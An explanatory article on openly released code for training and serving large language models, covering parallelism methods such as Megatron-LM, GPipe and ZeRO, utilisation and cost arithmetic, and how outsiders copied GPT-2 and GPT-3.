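# Open release of large-scale AI training and serving code

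## What training and serving code does

Large language models depend on software that their users never see. This infrastructure code collects and cleans the text a model learns from, spreads the training over thousands of chips, and runs the finished model for the public. Since 2018, AI companies, chip makers and universities have published a great deal of it, sometimes along with a model and often without one. Publishing the code that trained a model could benefit people who want to check the work or those who own enough chips to repeat it. Who gains depends on what each piece of code does and how much a training run costs.

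A language model is a very long list of numbers and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The numbers are its parameters, and their values after training are its weights. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication, which developers run on GPUs, chips first designed for graphics that can do many multiplications at once.

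### From raw text to a user

Beam, a model from the startup Reflection AI, is a convenient example because Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers every stage. Beam is a mixture of experts (MoE). In 49 of its 52 layers, 256 smaller blocks of parameters, called experts, replace the usual large block, and a small component called a router picks 8 of them for each token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but it uses only 23.4 billion of them, the active parameters, to process any one token. This reduces the arithmetic per token but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, Beam takes up about a terabyte.

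The first layer of code is the data pipeline. Reflection started from 245 billion web pages, extracted the text with its own parser and dropped exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. Further programs sorted these by subject, removed near-duplicates and threw out poor text. These steps cut the English text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion, while pages in other languages went through a separate process. The details of such code matter a good deal. Reflection found that a widely used set of quality filters would have deleted 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens it had chosen from web pages on mathematics, programming and science. Adding source code, scanned documents and other material brought the total to 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and Reflection used some of them more than once to reach 23.8 trillion for training.

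The training framework then divides the model and its data among the chips (by examples, within a layer, by groups of layers or by experts) and runs the training. Reflection's framework, Unicron, began as a copy of Megatron-LM, a public framework from Nvidia, and ran on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs for 21.9 days. Failures are frequent at that scale, and the run restarted 103 times from states the framework had saved. The median wait before the next training step was 9.7 minutes, but a typical restart lost about an hour, including the slow return to full speed.

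Chips that share a model have to exchange partial results constantly, and a communication library handles the transfers. Reflection used Nvidia's general library, NCCL, plus HybridEP, open-source code for the traffic specific to MoE models, in which each token travels to the chips that hold its experts and the results travel back. Each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth inside a rack but only 400 gigabits (0.05 terabytes) per second between racks, so Reflection arranged the model to keep the pieces of any one layer inside a rack.

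This code relies on kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a chip. Reflection's kernel for a minor rescaling operation, repeated throughout the model, occupied so much of each chip that NCCL's kernels had to wait. Replacing it cut the time per training step by 10 per cent. A public kernel also affected the model's design. Reflection used the open-source FlashAttention-4 to compute attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, but encountered a correctness bug on the new chips at the internal size its earlier models had used. It halved that size and saw no loss of quality.

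The last part is the serving engine, also called an inference engine, which runs the model for many users at once. It groups their requests, assigns them to chips and maintains the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves reprocessing the whole text for each new token. Reflection used SGLang, a public engine, and needed it long before Beam had any users, because serving code is also a large part of training code. During reinforcement learning, late in training, a serving engine generates the model's attempts at tasks, and the training program rewards the good ones. Reflection ran this stage on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating text for every chip that updated the weights.

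AI developers have much of this stack in common. AMD, Nvidia's rival in AI chips, trained its own MoE model in 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that runs on top of Megatron-LM, with FlashAttention for attention and SGLang for generating text. Reflection's account also mentions all three.

### What a training run costs

A simple rule gives the arithmetic in a training run:

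operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

People in the field write the number of operations needed for training as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the forward pass takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Serving a finished model needs only the forward pass, so *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, counts about 2 operations per active parameter per token.

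For Beam's main training run, the rule gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For AMD's Instella-MoE, with 2.8 billion active parameters and 7.1 trillion tokens, it gives 1.2 × 10²³, about 28 times fewer.

How many chips and days this takes depends on the software, because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures what is left. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that models use, and MFU is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations:

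MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) differs from the "GPU utilization" shown on dashboards. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that when a chip is mostly moving data to and from memory, GPU utilization can stay high while MFU falls.

Training a small model with 1 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ operations. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for Nvidia's GB200 chip. At an MFU of 20 per cent, the chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the job takes 12 million chip-seconds, or about 3,330 chip-hours. Doubling the MFU to 40 per cent halves this to about 1,670 chip-hours, with the same chip and the same model.

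Beam's training run can be used to test the rule. At peak speed its 6,144 chips would have finished in 2.8 days. Reflection measured an MFU of 21 per cent in steady running and 18 per cent on average, counting the slow periods after restarts. At 18 per cent, the rule predicts 15.5 days. The run took 21.9 days, of which about 16.9 went into steps that survived into the final model, so the prediction was within 10 per cent. The other five days went to crashes, reloading, lost work and a period when Reflection used the cluster for something else. This waste also depends partly on code. Fixes that Reflection installed before the last fifth of the run raised the productive share of the time from 73 to 92 per cent.

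Comparing MFU figures between developers can be misleading. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming above 40 per cent. Beam reached 21 per cent, but it is an MoE model, and such models do little arithmetic for the amount of data their chips must exchange. Developers also calculate MFU differently. Reflection's formula leaves out the core arithmetic of attention, which was about 2 per cent of the total in Beam's main run. *Format-Aware Fusion* includes this arithmetic, which is 22 per cent of the total for its 8-billion-parameter model. Beam's MFU fell to 7.7 per cent in a later stage with texts of 512,000 tokens, and some of that fall may be due to the attention arithmetic that Reflection's formula leaves out.

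### What a lab can publish

AMD's Instella-MoE release includes the weights from each major stage of training, the training code, the settings and the list of data sources.

The PyTorch Foundation publishes code that isn't tied to a particular model. Its projects include PyTorch, the general library that much of the field's software is built on; DeepSpeed, a training framework; and vLLM, a serving engine. According to Simpson (2026), in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, vLLM still had a new version every two weeks as of December 2026.

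Reflection AI released Beam's weights without the training code. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, lists what came with them: recipes for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), tools for measuring how such changes affect the model, ready-made settings for several serving engines, and some kernels. Neither Unicron nor the data pipeline is on the list. The technical report describes both at length, which is of some use to an engineer writing a similar program, but it doesn't provide code that can be run.

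*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) separates the components that headlines tend to group together as "open source" and examines what access to each lets people do. Weights are useless alone, but with the code that defines the model's architecture, anyone can run or fine-tune the model very cheaply. Training code lets an outsider who has data train such a model from scratch. The paper also lists tacit knowledge, which only a lab's own researchers and engineers have. This knowledge often helps in training an advanced model and is sometimes necessary.

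The right to use code published online comes from its licence. Training and serving code commonly has a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licences let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the code free of charge, provided the copyright notice and licence text stay with it. They do not require anyone to publish their changes, whereas "copyleft" licences, such as the GPL that covers Linux, require this of people who distribute an altered version. Megatron-LM's licence allowed the Swiss *Apertus 1.5* (2026) to release its altered version and Reflection to keep its own, Unicron, in-house.

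A licence covers only the material it names. Beam's weights are licensed under Apache 2.0, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, but that licence doesn't give anyone a right to the code that produced them.

### Reproducing a result and building a model

Reproducing a result means running the original code on the original data with the original settings and checking whether the outcome matches the published one. Someone building a new model instead uses all or part of the code to train something else. Reproduction can fail if any one ingredient is missing, even the order of the training examples. A builder needs less from the original release, since a good framework and a serving engine are enough, but has to supply the data, the design and the chips.

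Most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are of little use for reproduction. Liu and colleagues name GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the strong recent ones, and observe that most such releases disclose their training data and full recipes only partly or not at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of model design, has the opposite gap. It came with recipes and test results for 48 models but not their weights, so anyone who wants to examine those models has to train them again.

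*SwaFlow* (2026) is an example of both uses. Its developers built a new kind of language model with TorchTitan, a public training framework, and a public collection of text from *Olmo 3* (2025), an earlier release that included every stage of its own training. They published 386 saved states of their training runs, mostly 40 billion tokens apart, and the order of the data. Outsiders can load and measure any of these states, or resume the run from it to see whether it goes the same way. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made Olmo 3, has also made small models for researchers with modest hardware. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents five of them, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with training code and saved states.

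Saved states reduce the compute needed to check a model, and the 6ND rule gives an estimate of how much. The following figures for Instella-MoE assume chips with the GB200's peak speed and an MFU of 20 per cent. (AMD used its own chips, so its real figures will differ.) Running the finished weights over a billion tokens of test text would take one chip about three hours. After the main run, AMD used a shorter stage to train three variants on roughly 100 billion tokens each and average them. Repeating that stage from the saved weights would take about 2,800 chip-hours, or two weeks on an eight-chip server. Repeating the main run would take 66,000 chip-hours, which is more than eleven months on the same server or less than three days on 1,000 chips.

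## Public code for splitting a model across many chips, 2018 to 2021

In 2018, chip memory was a serious obstacle to training large models, even on clusters with enough chip-hours. Adding chips sped up training for a model that fitted on one chip, but a larger model usually needed software written specifically for it. In *GPipe*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) called efficient methods of dividing a model "extremely hard to design and implement" and noted that most worked for only one architecture and one task. Less than three years later, code that anyone could download ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs.

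### Where the memory goes

The weights are only a small part of what a chip has to store during training. *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), uses the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up 3 GB at 2 bytes each, yet standard software could not train it on a GPU with 32 GB of memory.

The usual method, mixed-precision training, does most of its arithmetic with 2-byte numbers because chips process them quickly. For every parameter it stores the weight and the gradient, a number that shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in that weight. Adam, one of the most popular methods of updating weights, adds two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, at 4 bytes each. It also works on a more exact 4-byte copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register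 in a 2-byte number. The total is

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (exact copy) + 4 + 4 (averages) = 16 bytes per parameter

GPT-2 therefore needs 24 GB for these model states, as Rajbhandari and colleagues call them. Training also produces activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the backward pass needs. For GPT-2 and a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens, they take up another 60 GB. A program can discard most of them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches them. This reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

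GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so its model states take up 2.8 TB. These alone would have filled 35 of Nvidia's largest GPUs in early 2021, which had 80 GB of memory each.

### Copying the model

Data parallelism, the simplest way to use many chips, does not help with this. Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018) describe the standard version in *Mesh-TensorFlow*. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model. At each step, the program splits the batch of training examples among the chips, and each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its share to compute a gradient for every parameter. The chips then combine their gradients, and each updates its own copy of the weights. The copies stay identical because they start with the same weights and apply the same combined gradient.

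If N chips have equal shares of the batch, and g₁ to g_N are their average gradients, the combined gradient is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

This is the average over the whole batch, so apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one chip had done all the work.

The chips combine their gradients with an operation called an all-reduce, which usually has two steps. In the first, called reduce-scatter, each chip adds up the gradients from all the chips for one slice of the model. In the second, called all-gather, the chips share these sums until each chip has the full set. Each step moves about as many numbers through each chip as the model has parameters.

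Batch size, like memory, limits data parallelism. Each chip needs at least one example per step, and beyond some point larger batches make a model learn less from each example. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with batches of about 1,500 texts but used roughly 10,000 GPUs, so data parallelism alone could not have used them all.

### Splitting each layer

Google's Mesh-TensorFlow, published in November 2018, lets users divide any dimension of a model's arrays among chips in the same way as the batch dimension. The user names each dimension, arranges the chips in an imaginary grid and writes a short layout that assigns dimension names to the sides of the grid. One layout might divide "batch" among the rows of chips and "hidden", the width of a layer's inner part, among the columns. The program inserts the communication this requires.

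With this method, Shazeer and colleagues trained a language model with 4.9 billion parameters in 13 hours on 512 cores of Google's own AI chips, TPUs, and kept their largest models above 50 per cent of the chips' peak speed. Google published the code, but users had to find a good layout themselves. Some layouts are illegal, such as one that divides two dimensions of the same array along the same side of the grid. Others give correct results but save nothing, because every chip repeats the same time-consuming calculation. A 2020 survey, *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications*, reports that some features had been tested only on accelerators, TPUs in particular, and that the program sometimes detected GPUs but still ran most of the work on ordinary processors.

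Nvidia's Megatron-LM, from 2019, did much less. It handled only transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, and it used one fixed way of cutting them up, now called tensor parallelism. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, explain the cut. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a fixed curve called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

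Y = GeLU(XA)

Z = YB

To share this between two chips, Megatron-LM cuts A by columns into A₁ and A₂, and B by rows into B₁ and B₂. Both chips have all of X. One computes Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and the other Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂), and they need no communication for this, because each column of the product XA depends on only one column of A. Each chip then multiplies its half of Y by its half of B. It now has a matrix of full size in which every entry is only part of the correct sum, so the chips have to add their results:

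Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

This addition is an all-reduce, the only one the block needs in the forward pass. If Megatron-LM split A by rows, each chip would have only a partial sum of XA. The chips would then have to exchange results before applying GeLU, because the GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs.

The attention block is even easier to split because its "heads" already run in parallel. Each chip computes some of the heads, and a second all-reduce combines their output. The backward pass adds two more, so a layer needs four all-reduces per step, or six if the program recalculates activations.

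Megatron-LM cuts the same two matrices in the same places as Mesh-TensorFlow's "hidden" layout, so its mathematics was not especially new. But it required no new language or compiler, only a few communication operations inserted into ordinary PyTorch code. Slides on Megatron from the 2020 Hot Chips conference list a low barrier to entry and minimal changes to existing code among its goals.

Nvidia used Megatron-LM to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, at 15.1 petaFLOPs (15.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second). That was 76 per cent of the speed 512 GPUs would have reached if each had run as fast as one GPU on its own. The single GPU ran at 30 per cent of its peak, so the cluster ran at about 23 per cent of its peak.

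The four all-reduces per layer make the method practical only on chips with very fast connections. In the servers that Rajbhandari and colleagues used, links between GPUs in the same server carried 300 GB per second, while links between servers carried 12.5 GB per second. When they spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers with Megatron-LM, each GPU ran at less than 5 per cent of its peak speed.

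### Splitting the stack of layers

Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on different chips. The first chip might have layers 1 to 10, the second layers 11 to 20, and so on. Each chip passes only the activations from its last layer to the next chip, so the method works over slow links. But the second chip can't start until the first has finished, so in the naive version only one chip works at any moment.

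GPipe, which Google researchers presented the same month as Mesh-TensorFlow, reduces the time chips spend waiting for each other by splitting each batch into micro-batches. When the first chip finishes one micro-batch, it passes the output to the next chip and starts on another, and after a while all the chips are busy. The chips update the weights only when the whole batch is done, so the result is the same as without the pipeline.

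Some waiting remains at the beginning and end of each batch. Suppose the pipeline has p stages and the batch has m micro-batches, and that each stage takes a time t for the forward and backward passes of one micro-batch. A stage that never waited would finish in m × t. But the last stage has to wait for the first micro-batch to come through the p − 1 stages before it, and once it has sent its final result back it waits for the same p − 1 stages to finish. The other stages lose the same amount of time at other moments. Each stage is therefore idle for (p − 1) × t, and

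idle time ÷ ideal time = (p − 1) ÷ m

With 4 stages (p) and 8 micro-batches (m), the idle time is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent, of the ideal time. Huang and colleagues divide it by the total time instead, which gives (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1), or 27 per cent for the same pipeline.

Huang and colleagues found the chips' idle time negligible once there were at least four times as many micro-batches as stages. At that ratio, the formula for idle time gives nearly a fifth of the total time. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed*, a September 2020 post about the framework of that name, gives figures consistent with the formula, with an efficiency of 81 per cent at four times as many micro-batches as stages and 90 per cent at eight times. Huang and colleagues attribute GPipe's better result partly to its chips being able to recalculate activations while they wait.

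Increasing the number of micro-batches from one to 32 made training almost five times as fast for a transformer divided among eight TPU accelerators. GPipe's most demanding real use was a 6-billion-parameter model, split across 16 accelerators, that translated 102 languages into English. It outperformed separate models on 100 of the language pairs. Huang and colleagues also fitted an 83.9-billion-parameter transformer into 128 accelerators, but as a test of memory rather than a finished model.

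*Introducing GPipe, an Open Source Library* (Huang, 2019) announced the code in March 2019. Users had to provide only the number of stages, the number of micro-batches and a list of the model's layers, which GPipe then grouped into stages with roughly equal amounts of computation. But the model had to be expressible as such a list, and the code ran inside Lingvo, a Google framework. PyTorch users needed a separate version, which *torchgpipe* (2020) provided.

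GPipe runs all the forward passes of a batch before the first backward pass, so each chip must store activations for every micro-batch. More micro-batches reduce idle time but use more memory. In later schedules, each chip alternates between one forward pass and one backward pass after a short warm-up, and never has more unfinished micro-batches than the pipeline has stages. Narayanan and colleagues split the model into smaller groups of layers and gave each chip several of them. In a model with 16 layers on four chips, the first chip might have layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of 1 to 4. With v groups per chip, idle time falls by a factor of v, while communication grows by the same factor.

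### Dividing the training state

In ordinary data parallelism, every chip stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues reduced this duplication with ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), which makes each chip responsible for one slice, or shard, of the model. Each of ZeRO's three stages shards more of the model states.

In stage 1, each chip keeps Adam's averages and the full-precision copy of the weights only for its own shard. At the end of a step, it updates that shard and sends the new weights to the other chips. Stage 2 also shards the gradients. As the backward pass produces each gradient, the chips send it to the chip that will use it and then free the memory. Stage 3 also shards the 2-byte weights. Before a layer runs, the chips that hold its weights send them to all the others, which delete them once the layer is done.

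The first two stages of ZeRO need no more communication than plain data parallelism, which uses an all-reduce, consisting of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. ZeRO adds up the gradients with the reduce-scatter, updates the weights, and distributes the new weights with the all-gather. Stage 3 has to gather the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, which raises the traffic by half.

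For a model the size of GPT-3 on 1,024 chips, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Method | Bytes per parameter on each chip | Model states per chip | Numbers moved per chip and step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain data parallelism | 16 | 2,800 GB | 350 billion |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 4 + 12/1,024 | 702 GB | 350 billion |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 2 + 14/1,024 | 352 GB | 350 billion |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 16/1,024 | 2.7 GB | 525 billion |

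Stages 1 and 2 reduce the memory by factors of four and eight. Adding more chips can't reduce it much further, because every chip still holds all the 2-byte weights, which take up 350 GB for GPT-3. Only stage 3 fits the model onto an ordinary GPU without some other way of splitting it. The real requirement is higher than 2.7 GB, because that figure excludes activations and the layer weights that the chip has temporarily fetched from other chips.

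Microsoft's February 2020 announcement, *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, came with code for stage 1 of ZeRO, and stage 2 followed in May. Stage 3 was still only planned then, but by April 2021 Nvidia's researchers could test it through the DeepSpeed library. Stage 2 was enough for many users. On 128 GPUs, it needs about 27 GB per chip for a model with 13 billion parameters, which just fits into 32 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues trained models of that size with no other kind of splitting, whereas plain data parallelism had run out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters. PyTorch users could adopt ZeRO by changing a few lines of code, while tensor parallelism required them to rewrite the model.

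Microsoft combined ZeRO with Megatron-LM to train larger models, including Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters. Megatron-LM alone would have needed to split each layer across 16 GPUs, which was impossible because the model's 28 attention heads could not be divided evenly among them. ZeRO saved enough memory to split each layer across only four.

On 400 GPUs, ZeRO combined with Megatron-LM ran models of 100 billion parameters at more than 38 teraFLOPs per GPU, around 30 per cent of peak. Rajbhandari and colleagues reported a gain of up to tenfold over Megatron-LM alone, but they were comparing against Megatron-LM at its worst, with layers split across GPUs in different servers. At 60 billion parameters, for example, Megatron-LM alone split each layer across 64 GPUs, while the ZeRO version used 16, all in one server. Much of the gain came from being able to keep tensor parallelism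 within a single server, where it works well.

### Combining the methods

By 2020 the three ways of splitting a model were all public, and each had a different weakness. The September 2020 release of DeepSpeed combined them, using Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism within a server, a new pipeline engine between servers, and ZeRO stage 1 across copies of the model. Microsoft tried ten configurations of a 180-billion-parameter model on 800 GPUs. Those that used only tensor and pipeline parallelism were slow, and the one that left out tensor parallelism ran out of memory. The best configuration used all three in moderation. Microsoft also ran a trillion-parameter model on 800 GPUs, at 47 teraFLOPs per GPU.

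Narayanan and colleagues, who worked at Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, then studied how much of each kind of parallelism to use. The number of chips is p × t × d, where p is the number of pipeline stages, t is the number of chips that share a layer and d is the number of copies of the model. Tensor parallelism requires the most communication. With t = 8, the data each chip moves for every layer is seven times the size of one micro-batch's activations at one point in the model. A pipeline moves only twice the size of those activations per stage, half of it forward and half back, however many layers the stage has. The researchers' main rules are therefore to use tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server, add pipeline stages across servers until the model fits, and use all remaining chips for data parallelism. Poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism ran at as little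 as half the speed of good ones.

Their largest configuration had 1.008 trillion parameters and 128 layers. The eight GPUs in a server shared each layer, and 64 servers formed a pipeline, with two layers per server. Six such pipelines used 8 × 64 × 6 = 3,072 GPUs. Each GPU held about 2 billion parameters, whose model states took up 31.5 GB of its 80 GB of memory. A batch had 3,072 texts, 512 per pipeline. If each micro-batch was a single text, the idle time would be 63/512, or about 12 per cent, of the ideal computation time. Giving each server two separate one-layer slices would halve the idle time.

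The GPUs ran at 163 teraFLOPs each, 52 per cent of their peak. That figure includes the second forward pass that recalculates activations. Narayanan and colleagues counted 8 operations per parameter and token, while the 6ND rule counts 6, so the MFU was about 39 per cent. They timed training steps but did not train the model to the end, and estimated that training on 450 billion tokens at this speed would take 84 days. Their formula gives 34 days for GPT-3 on 1,024 GPUs, consistent with the "just over a month" that Nvidia announced.

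Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training would have taken about 40 months at the speed of Microsoft's trillion-parameter test seven months earlier. Most of the roughly thirteenfold increase in total speed came from hardware, with a factor of 3.8 from using more GPUs and about 2.4 from a newer model of GPU. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from the rise from 36 to 52 per cent of peak, which Narayanan and colleagues attribute partly to software (better kernels and a better pipeline schedule) and partly to faster links and larger scale.

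The paper also compares the combined method with ZeRO stage 3 for a GPT-3-sized model. On 384 GPUs they were almost equally fast, at 153 and 144 teraFLOPs per GPU. On 1,536 GPUs the combined method still reached 141, while ZeRO fell to 44. Quadrupling the number of GPUs shortened the estimated training time from 84 to 23 days with the combined method, but only from 90 to 74 days with ZeRO. The batch stayed at 1,536 texts, so each GPU went from processing four texts per step to one, while ZeRO still had to send it all the weights at each step. The test put ZeRO at a slight disadvantage because it left out tensor parallelism, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that combining ZeRO with tensor parallelism might help.

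Some of Megatron-LM's speed came from details that are hard to reproduce from a formula. After an all-reduce, all eight GPUs in a server hold identical results, and a simple program would send the same data to the next server eight times. Megatron-LM has each GPU send a different eighth through its own network card, and the receiving GPUs put the pieces together over their fast internal links. This made some configurations up to 11 per cent faster. Merging several small operations into single kernels sped up the GPT-3-sized model by 19 per cent. Nvidia published all of this in the Megatron-LM repository, so other developers could use these improvements without rediscovering them.

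### What users still had to supply

Megatron-LM users had to set p, t, d and the micro-batch size themselves, with the paper's rules as a guide. The best micro-batch size varied by model. Users also had to supply the training data and choose the model's design and training settings.

The hardware was harder to get than the code. Training a model the size of GPT-3 at the speeds Nvidia measured takes about 836,000 GPU-hours and requires fast connections between the GPUs. Nvidia took its measurements on its own supercomputer, Selene, where every server had eight 200-gigabit network cards for communication between GPUs and 850 switches linked the servers. One saved state of the trillion-parameter model took up 13.8 TB, close to the 14 bytes per parameter that remain when the gradients are left out. For people with less hardware, another part of Microsoft's September 2020 release moved model states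 into a server's ordinary memory, which made it possible to train a model of up to 13 billion parameters on a single GPU. This solves only the memory problem, because training GPT-3 on one V100, the GPU Microsoft used in its tests, would take about 288 years.

Nvidia and Microsoft had the clusters to train a larger model than GPT-3, and they combined their programs, Megatron and DeepSpeed, to do it. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* describes a model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens. The companies split each layer across 8 GPUs within a server and divided the layers into 35 pipeline stages, the same arrangement that Narayanan and colleagues had timed for a model of this size.

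Today's frameworks still divide models in these ways. PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) shards weights, gradients and optimizer states as ZeRO's stage 3 does, and TorchTitan, the framework used for SwaFlow, combines it with tensor and pipeline parallelism. Megatron-LM's central parts are now a library called Megatron Core. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from Nvidia, the library supports FSDP alongside tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. It also adds sequence parallelism, which divides the tokens of a text among chips, and expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. Nvidia recommends expert parallelism for the experts in an MoE model because tensor parallelism would cut their already small matrices into pieces too small to keep a chip busy.

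## Who managed to copy GPT-3 and how much open code helped, 2020 to 2022

Outsiders took much longer to copy GPT-3 than GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld its largest version for fear of misuse. By August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had put their own copy online. When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, its paper gave the model's design and training settings, but the company kept the weights and training software private, and users could reach the model only through OpenAI's servers. Meta did not offer researchers the weights of a similar model, OPT-175B, until May 2022. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were public throughout those two years, so public training code was clearly not enough by itself.

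### What Megatron-LM changed for GPT-2

*The Artefacts of Intelligence* (Shevlane, 2022), an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews, traces how outsiders copied GPT-2. Several relied on free time on Google's TPUs. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth, but Gokaslan said most of it was wasted. They trained ten models, and the first was the best. He thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. TPUs were the easy choice at first because Google's basic software could already handle the job. Gokaslan said Nvidia's GPUs could do it too, but with "a lot more code to write".

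Nvidia published that code in 2019 as Megatron-LM. According to Shevlane, this made it very easy for anyone with enough GPUs to train a GPT-2-like model, and Gokaslan said that a high school student with enough money could now do it. The student is hypothetical. Gokaslan had trained such a model once, and although that was with TPUs and other software, Gokaslan knew which part of the work Nvidia's code replaced.

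Connor Leahy trained a copy of GPT-2 as an undergraduate and later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to reproduce GPT-3. Leahy told Shevlane that copying GPT-2 had been a matter of plugging parts together, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines and was too much for one person. Leahy said DeepSpeed made the engineering manageable, but only for "five to 10 good engineers".

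### Nine models

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier, examines nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Cottier worked from public sources and consulted about 30 experts. He counts a model as GPT-3-like if it was trained to predict text one token at a time, uses all its parameters for every token (which excludes MoE models), took at least 10²³ operations to train (GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³), and had roughly as much training data as published scaling rules recommend for its size. Seven of the nine qualified. Cottier included the other two, Huawei's PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, as attempts that fell short.

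Well-funded companies caught up fairly quickly. DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020 but did not publish it for another year. The South Korean company Naver was the first to announce a GPT-3-like model, HyperCLOVA, in May 2021. Cottier found nine such models that preceded OPT-175B, none of which had widely available weights. An OpenAI employee had told Shevlane that the cost of computing would protect the company's lead for "a year, at best". That was about right for rival companies, but researchers waited 23 months for weights they could download.

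It is doubtful that OPT-175B replicated GPT-3. Cottier defined a replication as a model with the same architecture, trained from scratch, whose scores differ from the original's by no more than 2 per cent. OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, so it only just qualified. Cottier later commented that a new study would probably not count it as a successful replication. In that case, nobody is known to have replicated GPT-3 in those two years, and the 23 months are only the time it took for a similar model to appear.

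Meta published the training code for OPT-175B and a logbook of the run, but researchers had to apply for the weights. That summer, a large research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download. Few people had the hardware to run either model. Leahy estimated that equipment for a GPT-3-sized model cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### The cost of a training run

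Cottier estimates that the final training run of GPT-3 cost $12 million in computing, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $33 million. The estimate for OPT-175B is $1.7 million, with an interval of $1.5 million to $2.3 million. Including preliminary experiments and failed attempts raises the estimates to $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B.

Newer chips explain much of this sevenfold fall. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100 GPUs and Meta used A100s, which cost about the same to rent by 2022 but had 2.5 times the peak speed and 2.5 times the memory. Counting both advantages, Cottier concludes that an A100 could be up to six times as efficient, which would leave a factor of only about 1.2 for better software and everything else. But extra memory helps only indirectly, by letting developers use fewer chips and spend less time on communication, and how much this saves depends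 on the software. Counting only peak speed would leave a factor of about 2.8.

Meta's training speed suggests that some of the benefit came from public code. OPT-175B ran on 992 A100s at 147 teraFLOPs each, or 47 per cent of their peak. Narayanan and colleagues had measured about the same speed for a model of this size with Megatron-LM, which made up a significant part of Meta's training code. Software half as fast would have roughly doubled the cost of the run.

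### What held developers back

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise as the second. Cottier estimates that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries in the average project, with an interval of 3 to 81. The ranking partly reflects the choice of cases. A model counted as GPT-3-like only if its developer had used at least 10²³ operations on it, so every successful developer in the sample had a great deal of compute.

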